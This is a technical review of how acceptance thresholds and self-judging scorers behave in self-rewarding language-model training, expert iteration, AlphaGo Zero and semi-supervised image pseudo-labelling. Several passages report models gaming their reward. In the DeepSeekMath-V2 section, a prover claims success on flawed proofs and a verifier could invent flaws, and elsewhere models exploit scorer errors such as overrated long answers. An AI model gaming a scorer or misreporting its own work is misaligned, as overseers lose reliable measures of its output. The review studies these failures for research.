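Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.66% to 64.50% over the whole run, but the gain came in rounds 3 and 4, which trained only on responses. The run without a meta-judge ended at almost the same level. Over the first two rounds, when the judge was being trained, the mean score rose by at least 0.6 points but agreement ended where it had started. The higher scores therefore did not come with a better ranking, at least by GPT-4's standard.

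The meta-judge may still have helped in the early rounds. After round 2, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 was 61.57%, compared with 54.89% in the other run. Its agreement with humans also peaked then, before falling back to about the starting level. The researchers attribute the fall to growing differences between the model's responses and the human-written ones in that test.

The training used only the relative scores of responses to the same prompt, which helps explain how the model's writing could improve while its grades inflated. With a fixed threshold, grade inflation would have let through responses that the model would have rejected under its earlier grading.

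Even so, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists the inflation among the method's limitations. As training went on, responses scored closer to the maximum, which made further improvement hard to detect. The judge's tendency towards high scores sped up this saturation and made the judge worse at telling responses apart. The researchers also report that the meta-judge's preference for the first judgment limited improvement in round 3. They suggest a finer scale or direct comparisons between responses as possible solutions.

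### A second round that accepted more and better data

Training can also raise the acceptance rate by correcting a judge that was too strict. The clearest example is the method of Li and colleagues, which rates pairs of web passages and machine-written instructions and applies fixed thresholds of 4 and 4.5. In the second round, the updated model rates the same collection again.

One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand as high or low quality, and about 20% were high quality. The team then tested how well each round's judge could find the good ones with the stricter threshold. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are good, so the accepted error rate is one minus precision. Recall is the share of good pairs that the filter accepts. Together they give the acceptance rate:

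acceptance rate = recall × share of good pairs / precision

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accepted error rate | Acceptance rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.44 | 0.09 | 56% | about 4% |
| Second round | 0.52 | 0.44 | 48% | about 17% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 0.88 | 0.92 | 12% | about 21% |

The acceptance rate roughly quadrupled between the rounds, and the error rate among accepted pairs fell. The first judge had rejected 91% of the good pairs. The second judge gave higher scores to more of both the good and bad pairs, but the good ones gained far more.

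The second judge seems to have ranked the pairs better as well as graded them less strictly. Lowering the first judge's threshold would probably have let in weaker pairs and reduced precision below 0.44, but precision rose to 0.52 with the second judge. This evidence is thin because the first judge accepted only about 10 of the 250 pairs, so one more or one fewer error would change its precision by about 10 points. The rise in recall, from about 4 or 5 good pairs to about 22, is much more certain.

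The difference from Meta-Rewarding may come from what each method trains on. Li and colleagues' model learned from human-written passages and 3,200 human-made examples, and nothing in its training rewarded high ratings. Meta-Rewarding trained the judge on the ratings the model itself preferred. But the two experiments also differ in their models, prompts and data, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

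In the second round, 39% of the pairs in the full collection reached a threshold of 4, and 41,821 pairs (8.3%) reached 4.5. The 8.3% is half the rate inferred for the hand-labelled pairs, so the hand-labelled pairs probably don't represent the full collection, and the first-round figure of 4% should not be applied to it.

The counts show how sensitive such a filter is to small shifts in score. If every score rose by half a point, all the pairs that now score at least 4 would reach 4.5, and a threshold of 4.5 would accept 39% of the collection instead of 8%. Meta-Rewarding's mean score rose by slightly more than half a point in two rounds.

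### A reward model that filters its own labels

Some systems use a separate reward model as the judge, a language model that outputs a score instead of a written grade. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained one on 15% of a human preference dataset and used it to label the rest. Each item is a question with two answers, and the model gives each answer a probability of being good.

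The filter uses fixed thresholds. It first selects items where one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few items qualify (600 was enough on one dataset), it instead selects items whose scores differ by at least 0.3. If too few meet that condition, training stops. Scores of 0.60 and 0.40 meet the first condition, while scores of 0.95 and 0.60 meet only the second because the model rates both answers as good.

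The loss for an accepted item is max(0, Δ − (s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ is the score of the answer the model preferred, s₂ is the score of the other answer, and Δ is the target gap between them. If the gap is smaller than Δ, training widens it, even when the model preferred the wrong answer. An accepted mistake can therefore pass the threshold more easily in the next round. Unlike the loss for hard pseudo-labels, this loss stops widening the gap once it reaches Δ.

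The reward model improved substantially on most datasets. The results for Llama 3 8B show how often it gave the higher score to the answer preferred in held-out data:

| Dataset | 15% of the human labels | After self-labelling | All the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summarize | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback (labels from GPT-4) | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
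| StackOverflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

These figures measure the order of the two scores, so they don't show whether 0.55 marked the same standard in every round. Huang and colleagues also tried stricter pairs of thresholds, such as 0.75 and 0.25, and found that the loosest pair was the most consistent. If a model is calibrated, answers that score 0.55 are good only slightly more than half the time.

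The first round generally selected the most data and brought the largest gain, 4.5 points on average. The second round helped least, and on UltraFeedback it made Llama 2 13B slightly worse. Huang and colleagues think the model had little left to learn from more examples of clear differences. In the third round they switched to the condition on the gap, and the model began to score answers of similar quality further apart. The paper plots the amount of data for each round but doesn't give the error rate among the accepted data.

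Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward model converges and does not get worse. The proof assumes that in every round, the model's labels beyond the thresholds are right more than half of the time. Calibration drift could break that assumption. Even if it holds, almost half of the accepted labels could be wrong, and Huang and colleagues argue only informally that such labels lead to a better model.

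### When the candidates become alike

The score gap can also shrink because the responses converge. In the 2025 paper on Temporal Self-Rewarding, the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, so inflation in the model's own judge could not affect them.

The gap could also have narrowed because the model's own judge, which still picked the two responses, got worse at choosing. But the internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses also became more similar, which suggests that the responses themselves converged. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gradients in DPO is at most a constant times the distance between these representations, so the training signal disappears as the responses become alike.

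If the scores for a prompt's responses converged, a threshold filter would keep either all of the responses or none. When seven responses score between 2.5 and 4.5, a threshold of 4 keeps only the higher-scoring ones. When they all score between 4.2 and 4.4, the same threshold keeps all seven, and a threshold of 4.5 keeps none.

The proposed method takes many of the rejected responses from the initial model, whose writing does not improve. The current judge scores old and new responses together, so the comparison does not depend on scores from earlier rounds. The full method also takes some of the chosen responses from a temporary, further-trained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 29.4%, from 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. Without the further-trained model's responses, the method reached 29.1%, but with more rounds.

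### When the ranking changes from round to round

Selecting responses by relative score works only if the ranking is reliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CREAM*, measured how much the ranking changed between rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size graded poorly when prompted to act as judges, so the researchers scored each response by how much more likely the model had become to produce it since the start of training. They then had two successive versions of the model rank the same five responses to each prompt.

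In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3, the first two versions of the model ranked 39% of response pairs in the same order and the next two ranked 46% in the same order, while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. The first two versions chose the same best and worst response for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance. With Llama 2, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 40.1% over two rounds.

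CREAM uses this agreement to soften the training. If two versions agree on a share C of the pairs, it trains on the current ranking with weight C and on the reversed ranking with weight 1 − C. When C is 0.5, the two rankings roughly cancel out. Agreement between successive versions of Llama 3 rose to 73% and then 92%, and Llama 2 finished at 50.5% accuracy instead of 40.1%. Two versions can agree and both be wrong, however, and softer training probably also makes successive versions more alike.

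The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also concerns agreement within the model. It defines κ as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 0.1 for every prompt, κ is 10, and if it is 0.5, κ is 2. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the influence of a poor starting κ shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. A round counts as a failure for a prompt if the model gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half.

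A model can meet this standard by becoming certain of a response, whether the response is right or wrong. If a filter accepted responses to which the model assigned a probability above 0.5, the process that the theory describes as success would raise the filter's acceptance rate in both cases.

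## Expert iteration with exact checkers, frozen scorers and trained scorers

Self-rewarding systems use the model's own judgment to decide which of its answers are good. Expert iteration instead uses search or repeated sampling to find answers better than the model usually gives, then trains the model to produce them directly. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why search and training complement each other. A search can find a strong move in one position, but its result doesn't carry over to other positions, whereas a neural network can generalise. In the board-game version by Anthony and colleagues, the network guides the next search by proposing moves, estimating who is winning, or both.

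A language model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has about a 97% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 attempts. The correct solutions then have to be picked out by an exact checker, a frozen reward model or a scorer that is also being trained, and a fixed acceptance threshold behaves differently with each.

### Exact checkers

Singh and colleagues tested a form of expert iteration called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. In a separate experiment, it wrote 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks. The researchers checked the maths against answer keys and the programs against test cases. Each round, they fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that passed, instead of continuing from the last round's model.

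Liu and colleagues define the acceptance rate of such a loop formally. For a single question q and a model with parameters θ, it is

α(θ, q) = P(s(q, a) ≥ τ), with the answer a drawn from the model

The acceptance rate for the whole question set, Z(θ), is the average of α(θ, q) over all questions. With an exact checker, α(θ, q) is the model's chance of solving the question and Z(θ) is its accuracy on the set. If the questions also stay the same, a real rise in Z(θ) means that the model gives correct answers more often. A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean is also exact, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

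### What a rising pass rate can hide

A model can produce more passing answers on its training problems without getting better at new ones. In the ReST-EM experiments, performance on the training problems rose steadily with every round. On new MATH problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and on new coding tasks, the second round made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the coding set has only about a third as many problems as MATH. The checker applied the same standard throughout, but the acceptance rate measured success on problems the model had already trained on.

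Easy problems can also dominate the accepted data. With 32 attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one it solves 10% of the time yields about 3. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most 10 solutions per problem, which lowers the ratio in this example from 9:1 to about 3:1. The cap doesn't help with problems the model never solves. The model found a correct solution to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems, so the other third added no training data.

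STaR and similar methods check only the final answer, so they can also accept wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer. Zelikman and colleagues warn that many poor explanations pass this check on tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions. They leave filtering these out as an open problem.

A small calculation shows how much the type of question matters. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on a share r of the questions and always gets those right, and that it guesses on the rest with a chance g of being right. Then

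acceptance rate = r + (1 − r)g

share of accepted answers that are lucky guesses = (1 − r)g / (r + (1 − r)g)

With r = 0.4 and yes-or-no questions (g = 0.5), the filter accepts 70% of answers, and 43% of those are lucky guesses. If the answers are numbers and a guess is right 1% of the time, lucky guesses make up 1.5% of the accepted data. The acceptance rate also understates progress on yes-or-no questions. If r rises from 0.4 to 0.6, acceptance rises only from 70% to 80%.

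STaR also includes a step called rationalisation, which can raise the number of accepted answers without improving the reasoning. When the model fails a problem, the system shows it the correct answer and asks for an explanation that leads there. Checking the final answer then tests little, because the model has already seen it. In early experiments, Singh and colleagues found that this step substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and they left it out of ReST-EM.

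The problem persists in much stronger models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with rewards for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to approve incorrect ones, even those with obvious flaws.

### More accepted data, up to a point

With an exact checker, a higher acceptance rate also helps the next round, because a better model passes more answers and so has more data to train on. Liu and colleagues turn this feedback into a guarantee. If x is the model's accuracy before a round, its accuracy afterwards is, with high probability, at least

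F(x) = 1 − k/√x

This version leaves out two small correction terms. The constant k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions per round. The result assumes that nearly every question's acceptance rate is at least some fixed fraction of the average, so it would not apply to a set that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones.

If k is 0.2, for example, and the starting accuracy is 30%, the guaranteed accuracy is 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three, and then levels off. From 4%, the formula gives zero, so it guarantees nothing. From 90%, it gives 79%, which is below the starting point. With a quarter of the questions, k doubles to 0.4, and the guarantee falls below the current accuracy from every starting point. These are lower bounds, so a real model can do better.

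The experiments show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used one answer per question and varied the number of questions per round. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

| Questions per round | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 27.5% | 21.6% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| 1,200 | 27.5% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
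| 1,800 | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.1% | 30.3% |
| 2,400 | 27.5% | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.7% |

The numbers of accepted answers were not reported, but if the acceptance rate in the first round was close to the test accuracy, the smallest run trained on about 165 and the largest on about 660. All four runs used the same filter with the same standard, yet the smallest run made the model worse, so a set of correct answers can be too small to help.

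Starting accuracy also affected the results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 6.1% to 5.6% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on a set of easier problems.

Sampling more answers per question adds more hard questions to the training set. If each answer passes with probability α, and the loop tries each question up to m times and keeps the first answer that passes, the question enters the training set with probability 1 − (1 − α)^m. With one attempt, a question with α = 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter as one with α = 0.1. With 16 attempts, the easy question is almost certain to enter and the hard one has an 81% chance. In the largest GSM8K run, raising m from 1 to 16 lifted the final accuracy from 30.7% to 32.9%. Because m affects the share of questions that enter the training set, that share is comparable between rounds only if m stays the same.

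As in EasyRL, harder questions in later rounds can lower the acceptance rate even while the model improves. Liu and colleagues compared an easy-to-hard schedule with a fixed mixture on ten types of maths problem. Moving completely from easy to hard changed final accuracy by −6.6 to +10.6 points.

The theory assumes that the scoring function s and the threshold τ never change. The guarantee for one round becomes the starting point for the next, which works only if both rounds use the same s and τ. If the scorer is also being trained, the accuracy guaranteed under sₜ does not determine the acceptance rate under sₜ₊₁. A scorer that becomes more lenient would accept more samples as training data, but the proof would no longer guarantee that this data improves the model.

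### Frozen reward models

Many tasks, such as translation, have no exact checker. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023) uses a learned reward function instead. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this function models human preferences, and the method alternates between generating a dataset and training on it offline.

ReST also changes its threshold on purpose. Singh and colleagues describe it as using each batch of generated data for several training steps and raising τ from one step to the next. Suppose a batch has 1,000 candidates, of which 400 score at least 0.7, 200 at least 0.8 and 80 at least 0.9. As τ rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the acceptance rate falls from 40% to 20% to 8% within a single round, although neither the candidates nor the scorer has changed. Acceptance rates from different rounds should therefore be compared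 at the same τ.

A frozen reward model can't inflate its scores for old candidates, but it makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then a candidate that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in quality, and the other point is error. The split is the same at every score, so raising the threshold increases the average quality and the average error of accepted candidates equally.

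Such errors also affect the next round's candidates if the model can imitate what causes them, for example by writing the long answers that the scorer overrates. Rescoring old candidates would not reveal this, because their scores stay the same.

Some later systems train the answer model first and the scorer afterwards. *ReST-RL* (2025) first trains the model that generates answers, using a reward-based filter. After that model has stopped changing, *ReST-RL* trains a second model, called a value model, to estimate how promising a partial answer is. The value model guides the search and selects the final output. Because the answer model no longer changes, the value model keeps scoring the same kind of candidate it was trained on.

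### AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing itself, combined a score threshold with a scorer that was constantly being trained. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimating the current player's chances. Before each move, a search of 1,600 simulated continuations improves on both outputs. Training then adjusts the probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the value towards +1 if the current player went on to win and −1 if not.

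To save computing time on clearly lost games, the program resigned when the search value fell below a threshold, v_resign. Resigning works much like accepting a pseudo-label, because the winner recorded in the training data comes from the program's own estimate instead of from the finished game. If the resigning player could still have won, the record is wrong for every position in that game. Training on it lowers the value of similar positions, which makes the program more likely to resign in them later.

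A constant threshold would have been unreliable, since the network started from random weights and changed throughout training. A value of −0.9 could be little better than noise from an early network but mean a nearly certain loss from a late one. Silver and colleagues therefore had the system adjust the threshold, v_resign, automatically so that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games the program could have won by playing on.

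Measuring wrongful resignations requires games played to the end, so the system switched resignation off in 10% of the self-play games, or about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each iteration. These games could be used to check whether a player whose value had dropped below a possible threshold went on to win.

The right threshold can be found from such games by recording the lowest value that the eventual winner reached in each one. If 5% of winners fell below −0.85 at some point, a threshold of −0.85 would have made 5% of the games end in a wrongful resignation. Suppose the network's estimates later become more extreme, and 5% of winners now fall below −0.93. Moving the threshold to −0.93 keeps the error rate at 5%, whereas leaving it at −0.85 would cause more wrongful resignations. (These values are invented.) With 2,500 games, the measured rate has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage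 points.

This calculation counts wrongful resignations as a share of all games. Silver and colleagues' description could also mean a share of resigned games only, which would be a stricter limit and closer to an accepted error rate.

The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, so the check has a standard outside the network. But the same network plays both sides, and a player in a lost position may still win because its opponent makes a mistake. A resignation that counts as wrongful early in training might therefore be correct against a stronger opponent. The check also requires playing a tenth of the games to the end, even when the result is obvious.

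### When the reset threshold was not enough

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt the later AlphaZero algorithm for Go and copied the 5% rule, tracking the relevant quantile over a sliding window of recent games. Early in training, the network still overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. This made the stored games less varied, which Tian and colleagues warn could have led to a feedback loop and overfitting. They corrected the problem by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White.

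They do not explain why the 5% rule failed to prevent this, but there are two likely reasons. A single error rate for both players can hide a much higher rate for one of them, just as an overall acceptance rate in pseudo-labelling can hide neglected classes. A sliding window also lags behind the network. Their system produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, but a game took about an hour, so the games in the window came mostly from older networks.

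AlphaGo Zero also had a threshold for the network itself. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training games. An equally strong network would win 50% on average, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so it would pass by chance only about 2% of the time. AlphaZero dropped this test and used every new network at once. When Tian and colleagues trained small networks both ways for 12 hours, the one trained without the test won all 100 games between them. They attribute this mainly to the time saved by not waiting for evaluations.

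The 55% threshold is constant, but the opponent changes whenever a new network passes. Tian and colleagues found a related problem with ratings based on games between successive networks, which rise as long as each network beats the one just before it, even if it would lose to an earlier one. They call these ratings "inflated" and found that comparing networks at shorter intervals inflated them further. A tournament among all the saved networks showed a loss of skill partway through training that did not appear in the successive ratings.

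### A verifier that trains alongside the prover

The rules of Go determine the result of every finished game, but no exact checker exists for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, so a system that learns to write them needs a trained verifier. An earlier system, *ReST-MCTS*, retrains its process reward model each round with rewards inferred from the previous round's search, but it relies on problems with known answers.

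DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao et al.) uses one model to write proofs and another to verify them. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. For each of these, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's, so giving a fatally flawed proof a score of 1 produced a reward of 0.

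A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier", also on expert labels, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Adding its verdicts to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so part of the rise may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier.

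As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and a verifier trained on older proofs may miss them. Each iteration therefore starts by training the verifier, with labels for new and difficult proofs. At first, people provided these labels with help from the model. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-verifications and treats the analysis as valid if most of them confirm it.
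3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Repeated analysis makes the standard stricter. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight independent analyses miss it 17% of the time and 16 miss it 3% of the time. But repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a false flaw, only 4% of correct proofs would get through 64 analyses without one. The meta-verification step is meant to remove these false alarms. Neither repetition nor meta-verification helps with a kind of flaw that the verifier never notices.

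The top label therefore depends on whether any analysis identifies a real flaw, not on whether a score passes a threshold. This gives some protection against drift, since a verifier that drifted toward higher scores would still have to miss the flaw in every analysis for flawed work to get the top label. Shao and colleagues report good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure.

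They also found that the prover was lenient with itself. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was therefore changed to

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy and quality of the self-assessment)

A prover can earn a reward of 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof if it reports the flaw, but it earns 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. Meta-Rewarding had no such penalty, and its judge's scores rose.

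Some of the reported results rely on the final verifier's scores, so they would not reveal a blind spot in it that the prover had learned to exploit. The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the proofs. The system fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three 2024 and 2025 competitions, with proofs that had passed all 64 verification attempts. On the problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

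### A critic tied to tasks with checkable answers

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes another way to keep a trained scorer accurate. The model acts as a critic of its own responses to open-ended requests, such as creative writing. During training, the critic also trains on tasks where a program can check the result. This is meant to keep its judgments of open-ended responses accurate as the model's writing changes.

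The system also avoids a fixed cut-off. The critic compares responses to the same request in pairs, using a list of criteria, and ranks them. Training then uses each response's reward minus the average reward for that request, so a uniform rise in the rewards cancels out. (The report's formula contains a τ, but it stands for a constant that limits how far the model moves in one update.)

Neither measure guarantees a good ranking. A critic that learns to recognise correct code may still score flattering prose too highly, and subtracting the average would not remove that error. The report includes criteria meant to prevent the model from exploiting the critic. The report's benchmark results are for the finished model, so they do not show how much the critic's updates contributed.

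Other systems train the model that writes the grading criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains that model together with the model that writes the answers. It also describes two methods that alternate between training the criteria writer and training the judge that applies the criteria. In such a system, a score of 0.8 could mean meeting eight of ten easy criteria in one round and eight of ten difficult ones in the next. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would then become stricter, even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly.

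*Reward Engine* (2026) allows changes to the scorer only between periods of use. Before using a reward, the system tests it on counterexamples. If the reward fails, the system repairs it, and the repaired version must also pass the cases collected from earlier tests. The reward then stays frozen while it is in use. Freezing keeps the scale constant within each period, and retesting catches any repair that changes the verdict on a stored case. The tests could still miss a change in how the reward treats answers unlike the stored cases.

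## Thresholds that follow the score distribution

A system can let the scorer change and adjust the threshold to match, instead of freezing the scorer. The rules in this section adjust the threshold using data the training loop already has, so they require no new labels. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from pseudo-labelling of images.

### Keeping the top share

The simplest rule fixes the acceptance rate and lets the threshold vary. If r is the share to keep, the threshold in round t is the value τₜ for which

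P(sₜ(x) ≥ τₜ) = r

In practice, the system sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top r.

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, a threshold of 0.95 accepted 32.5% of the items at β = 2 and 85.8% at β = 10, only because the confidence curve had become steeper. Keeping acceptance at 32.5% at β = 10 would require a threshold of about 0.9999996, which would be hard to choose in advance. Accepting the most confident 32.5% selects exactly the items accepted at β = 2, because a steeper curve doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

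Rounding can spoil this by creating ties. In standard 16-bit precision, probabilities above about 0.9998 round to 1, so at β = 10 about 60% of the pool would tie for first place. Sorting by log-odds instead avoids the problem. No change of scale can break the ties that arise when a language-model judge gives many items the same grade. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same grade, so a top-30% rule would have to pick most of its items at random.

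### A running average of confidence

FreeMatch sets its threshold to the classifier's average confidence on unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues update it at every training step:

τₜ = λ · τₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · (average top confidence in the current batch)

The threshold starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so almost everything passes at first. The constant λ smooths differences between batches, and its exact value hardly matters. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, values from 0.9 to 0.9999 gave error rates between 4.90% and 5.03%.

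A second formula gives each class c its own threshold:

τₜ(c) = τₜ · p̃ₜ(c) / (largest p̃ₜ of any class)

Here p̃ₜ(c) is a running average of the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Suppose τₜ is 0.90, and the classifier gives ships an average probability of 0.12 and cats 0.06. If ships have the highest average, the threshold is 0.90 for ships and 0.45 for cats. This helps classes that would have too few examples accepted under a single threshold. But the formula gives the same low threshold to a class that really is rare.

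If every score rises by 0.05, the average rises by the same amount, so the accepted set doesn't change. A steeper confidence curve is harder to correct for. The table applies the average-confidence rule to the Gaussian example, where the classifier is right 84.1% of the time in every row. The two classes are symmetrical, so they share one threshold. The figures are calculated, not measured in a training run.

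| β | Threshold (average confidence) | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate | Acceptance rate with τ fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 51% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.841 | 60% | 5.6% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 0.917 | 71% | 7.7% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 0.966 | 84% | 10.8% | 85.8% |

The rule accepts far more data than the fixed threshold when confidence is low, which is its main purpose early in training. It also slows the later rise in acceptance but doesn't stop it, because the average confidence rises too slowly. As β grows without limit, the rule ends up accepting everything.

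### Thresholds tied to the labelled images

Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, measure confidence on the labelled images instead:

τₜ = 0.9 × (average top confidence on the labelled images in the batch)

If that average is 0.80, the threshold is 0.72. The rule uses the labelled images but not their labels, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether the confident predictions are right.

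The classifier also trains on those images, and when there are few labels, it soon fits them almost perfectly. Its average confidence on them then approaches 1 and the threshold settles near 0.9, so late in training AdaMatch's threshold is nearly fixed.

Berthelot and colleagues designed the method for labelled and unlabelled images of different kinds, such as clip art and photographs. On six such pairings, removing the relative threshold lowered average accuracy from 26.3% to 23.2%. Removing distribution alignment, which corrects the balance between classes, lowered it to 17.7%. When both sets of images came from the same source, the method's advantage over FixMatch with alignment was smaller.

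Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, use a schedule. Their filter keeps an image if its loss is at most

ρₜ = C · γ^−(t−1) · ρ̂

The loss measures how far the prediction for the strongly altered copy is from the pseudo-label, so lowering the limit ρₜ makes the filter stricter. The starting value ρ̂ is the average loss on the labelled images after a short warm-up. C is 1.0001 and γ is 1.27. The limit is divided by γ every 9 epochs until it reaches a floor of 0.05.

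For a hard label, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of e^−0.05, or 0.951, almost exactly FixMatch's threshold. If ρ̂ is 1, the limit reaches this floor after 13 steps, around epoch 127 of 1,024. Dash then also uses a fixed threshold for the remaining seven eighths of training, but applies it to the harder copy of the image. Only ρ̂ depends on the classifier, so the schedule doesn't adjust to how quickly confidence rises.

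### Splitting the scores into two groups

Zhu and colleagues replaced the cut-off with an estimate of how likely each label is to be correct. Their method, SPF, treats the confidence scores as a mixture of two groups, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels. After every epoch, it fits a Beta distribution to each group. Beta distributions suit scores between 0 and 1 because they can lean heavily towards either end. The fit doesn't use any labels, so SPF treats the group with the higher average score as the correct one.

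An image with confidence z then gets the weight

w(z) = π f₁(z) / (π f₁(z) + (1 − π) f₂(z))

where f₁ and f₂ are the fitted densities of the higher and lower groups and π is the share of images in the higher group. Suppose π is 0.6, and at a confidence of 0.9 the densities are 3 and 0.5. The weight is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9. If all scores later drift upward, the fitted curves move too, and a confidence of 0.9 earns a lower weight.

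The fit always lags slightly behind the classifier. In a toy problem, Zhu and colleagues made the classifier learn ten times faster, and the weights became so out of date that training collapsed. The fit also produces two groups whatever the data contain, so if nearly all the labels are wrong, the wrong ones with higher confidence still form the "correct" group.

SoftMatch (Chen and colleagues) weights each image using only the mean μ and variance σ² of recent confidence scores. Images that score at or above the mean get full weight, and an image with a lower score z gets exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²). Chen and colleagues show that, on their assumptions about the scores, the average weight is always at least half the maximum. This guarantees that training uses plenty of data, but the guarantee holds even when most of the labels are wrong.

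### Error rates with fixed and adaptive thresholds

These methods date from 2021 to 2023, and their original results are still the most direct comparison with FixMatch's constant threshold of 0.95. The table gives error rates in percent. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues copied their FixMatch figures from the original paper, while Wang and colleagues reran FixMatch.

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch, original | Dash | SPF | FixMatch, run again | FreeMatch |
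|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 13.81 | 13.22 | 7.46 | 7.47 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 5.07 | 4.56 | 5.01 | 4.86 | 4.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 48.85 | 44.76 | 42.22 | 46.42 | 37.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.29 | 27.18 | 26.61 | 28.03 | 26.47 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.60 | 21.97 | 21.73 | 22.20 | 21.68 |

SPF lowered the error rate by more than 6 points on both datasets with four labels per class, but by less than a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. FreeMatch follows the same pattern, and it did no better than the fixed threshold on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels.

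The largest gain in SPF's column, from 13.81% to 7.46% on CIFAR-10, is also the least certain, because Wang and colleagues got 7.47% from FixMatch with its threshold still at 0.95. They used different code and reported the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look better. In their runs, Dash did worse than FixMatch on the same task, at 8.93%. With so few labels, the choice of code and checkpoint can apparently matter as much as the threshold rule. The gain on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels is more convincing because it appears against both baselines. Zhu and colleagues also reran FixMatch there with the same shortened training as SPF, and the gap widened to 10 points.

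Scarce labels may not be the whole explanation. With 100 labels per class, SPF cut the error rate on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 49.13% to 43.72%. It gained less than a point in the last row of the table, with the same number of labels per class. Adapting seems to help most where the classifier is still often wrong, which usually happens because labels are scarce.

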